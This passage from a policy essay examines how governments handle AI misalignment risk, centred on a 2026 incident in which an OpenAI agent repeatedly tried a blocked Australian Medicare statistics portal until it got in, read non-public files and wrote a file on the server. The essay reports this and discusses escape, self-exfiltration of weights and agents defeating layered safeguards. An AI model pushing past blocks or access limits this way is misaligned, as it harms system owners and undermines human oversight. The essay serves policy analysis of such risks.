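Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a three-way comparison from a 2024 study by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. The first three rows below follow their version, and the last two apply it to misalignment.

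| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem people can measure and adjust |
| Aim | Defend against it | Govern better and build resilience | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |
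| A claim about misalignment | An escaped AI will destroy us unless we act tonight | Training can produce unwanted aims that tests miss | Unreliable agents are costly, but so is testing them |
| A likely measure | Soldiers seize a data centre | Developers must test models and report near misses | Parliament weighs the cost of testing against other uses of the money |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle column "risk-based securitization". Corry's separate term, "riskification", is clearer, because these precautions don't suspend any rules. The second and third columns often overlap, since a parliament can pass a precautionary law by its normal procedure.

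### Loss of control in existing law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The accompanying voluntary code of practice describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It allows two days for a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

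California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Illinois legislators pursued a similar approach in Senate Bill 315.

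Federal guidance covers less serious events, but it is voluntary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that on 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published practices for "control incidents". These are significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits of their task or of human oversight without direction from the operator or an adversary. The NSA, which usually deals with foreign powers, has therefore helped publish guidance on incidents that no adversary directed.

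### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, the portal blocked the agent several times before it found a way in. The agent read non-public files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The agent used an internal model without the usual public safeguards.

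Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
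| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. OpenAI's delay was not unusual for the industry. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents involving agents and found a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure.

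The government took nine days partly because it treated the breach as an ordinary hack. Services Australia rated it "low" in impact and called in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. It had not contacted the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when someone in the minister's office asked about it. Services Australia's security chief replied that his staff had first wanted to settle the matter "from a cyber incident perspective". They had handled the portal's vulnerability competently, but the question of why an AI agent had kept trying to get in after being blocked was one for the institute, which did not yet know about the breach.

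The laws above probably would not have shortened OpenAI's silence. The breach injured nobody, so it was not a loss of control under SB 53. The European rules would hardly have covered an unreleased model and a server in Australia. If the European code's five-day limit had applied from 12 August, the Australians would have heard 24 days sooner, but OpenAI could have argued that such a low-impact breach was not serious. Near misses like this fall below most legal thresholds, even though they warn of danger while doing little harm.

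### Parliament and the 18 recommendations

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents, and that reporting was still voluntary. The federal police told the inquiry they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The emails and texts became public on 23 November because a senator had asked for them.

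Meanwhile, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) had reviewed the government's arrangements. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* attributes the incident to a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity". On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations, but not its findings, and accepted every recommendation. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* quotes him telling reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour.

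The text of the recommendations is more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The fourth is that it explore ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as legal protection for companies that disclose them. The eighth is that officials consider a new crime for a company whose model does harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery.

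Albanese also announced a regulator with power to impose penalties, and six planned duties for developers:

- keep models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government of incidents quickly
- allow independent evaluation
- publish safety frameworks
- keep up with changing standards

The government plans to put the bill to Parliament in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that developers have no new duty to report anything until the bill passes.

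This was riskification through ordinary politics. Albanese said that the breach was serious but "minor" for personal privacy, and that other cases might be worse. He was describing conditions that could lead to harm. Nobody claimed that Australia's survival was at stake or asked to suspend a law. The measures are precautions with no end date, and unlike most official alarm about AI, they respond to misalignment itself.

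Some habits of security work did appear. The briefing for the minister treated the incident as classified, and the agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. But Parliament had the correspondence two months later. The government used threat language only for adversaries. In October the Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat in the hands of criminals and foreign states, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). In November the foreign minister, Penny Wong, warned that AI made foreign interference cheaper and harder to detect (quoted in UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security*, 2026).

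### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best case I know of in print for relying on measures like these. 

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread. The essay distinguishes a system's capability from its power, arguing that even a very capable system can do only as much damage as its access allows. Organizations are slow to hand over control where mistakes have serious consequences. A system would normally have to do well on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones, so people should notice a badly misaligned one early. The essay treats catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the dangers it discusses.

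They also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on such a catastrophe. Without one, a government should prefer policies that help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences for the systems an AI might attack. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations does badly by this standard, because it fails as soon as one outsider builds a powerful model. By then it has also concentrated power and left everyone else with less practice at defending themselves.

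The Medicare breach supports part of this. A human hacker could have used the same hole in the portal, so closing it protects against both human hackers and AI models. But the breach counts against their expectation about trust, because OpenAI gave a model internet access before anyone had shown that it would stop when denied access.

A more basic objection is that societies learn resilience from failures they survive, and the first serious failure of AI control might be irreversible. Precaution can address this only if smaller failures of the same kind happen first and somebody reports them. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some smaller failures do happen first, but a system that could wait until it was sure of success might give no such warning.

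An independent scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly raised a related doubt in September, in a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that the methods of aviation and medicine might not be enough for more capable agents. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

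If four safeguards each stopped 90 per cent of escape attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 10,000 would get past them all. But if, in 1 per cent of attempts, the agent had worked out how to defeat all four together, about one in 100 would succeed, and a fifth safeguard that the agent also understood would hardly help.

This is a good reason to prepare an emergency shutdown procedure, with rules written beforehand, as Scarry recommends. It is a weaker reason to govern by emergency measures in the meantime, because Australia's six duties would also produce much of the evidence officials need to recognize a real emergency.

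### Precaution without an end

Risk management can also go too far. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to monitor their own behavior, as research on counterterrorism has found. Because a risk can be reduced but not eliminated, there is always a case for another check, whereas an emergency has to end or be renewed, and someone may object to the renewal.

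OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Few people would mind a company searching its own test logs, but the same search of customers' sessions would include their medical questions, business plans and letters to lawyers. A company facing prosecution for failing to prevent harm would have a strong reason to run it. A law could limit this by confining routine monitoring to developers' own tests, setting a deadline for deleting records, and requiring officials to get a warrant for a named person's sessions. Legislators could also make the monitoring powers expire at intervals while keeping the duty to report incidents.

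### Bringing an issue back from emergency

Suppose a government has already seized several data centres after an AI escaped. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest a two-stage path, from threat to risk and then from risk to ordinary politics. In the first stage, officials would publish an account of what happened, return the data centres once a court was satisfied that the AI was gone, and hand any continuing work to a civilian regulator. In the second, legislators would debate that regulator's budget and rules as they do any other regulator's.

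US atomic energy policy moved partly from security control to ordinary politics. In 1946 Congress gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and made most knowledge about it secret. In 1954 it allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence, and in 1975 a separate regulator took over safety supervision from the commission, which had also been promoting the industry. Weapon designs stayed secret throughout. Officials can therefore return parts of an issue to ordinary politics while keeping the rest under security control, but AI is harder to divide this way because an office assistant is harder to tell apart from a hacking tool than a reactor is from a bomb.

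Rival states need another route to ordinary politics. Besides the three outcomes described earlier, Hansen identifies stabilization, in which opponents still distrust each other but accept terms that allow ordinary dealings, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during détente. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents could serve this purpose if both governments use it to discuss accidents, not to make accusations.

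Dropping the security measures is not enough by itself to bring misalignment risk under ordinary politics. When President Trump revoked the reporting duties Biden had imposed on AI companies, Congress had passed no ordinary law to replace them, so the companies again decided what to disclose.
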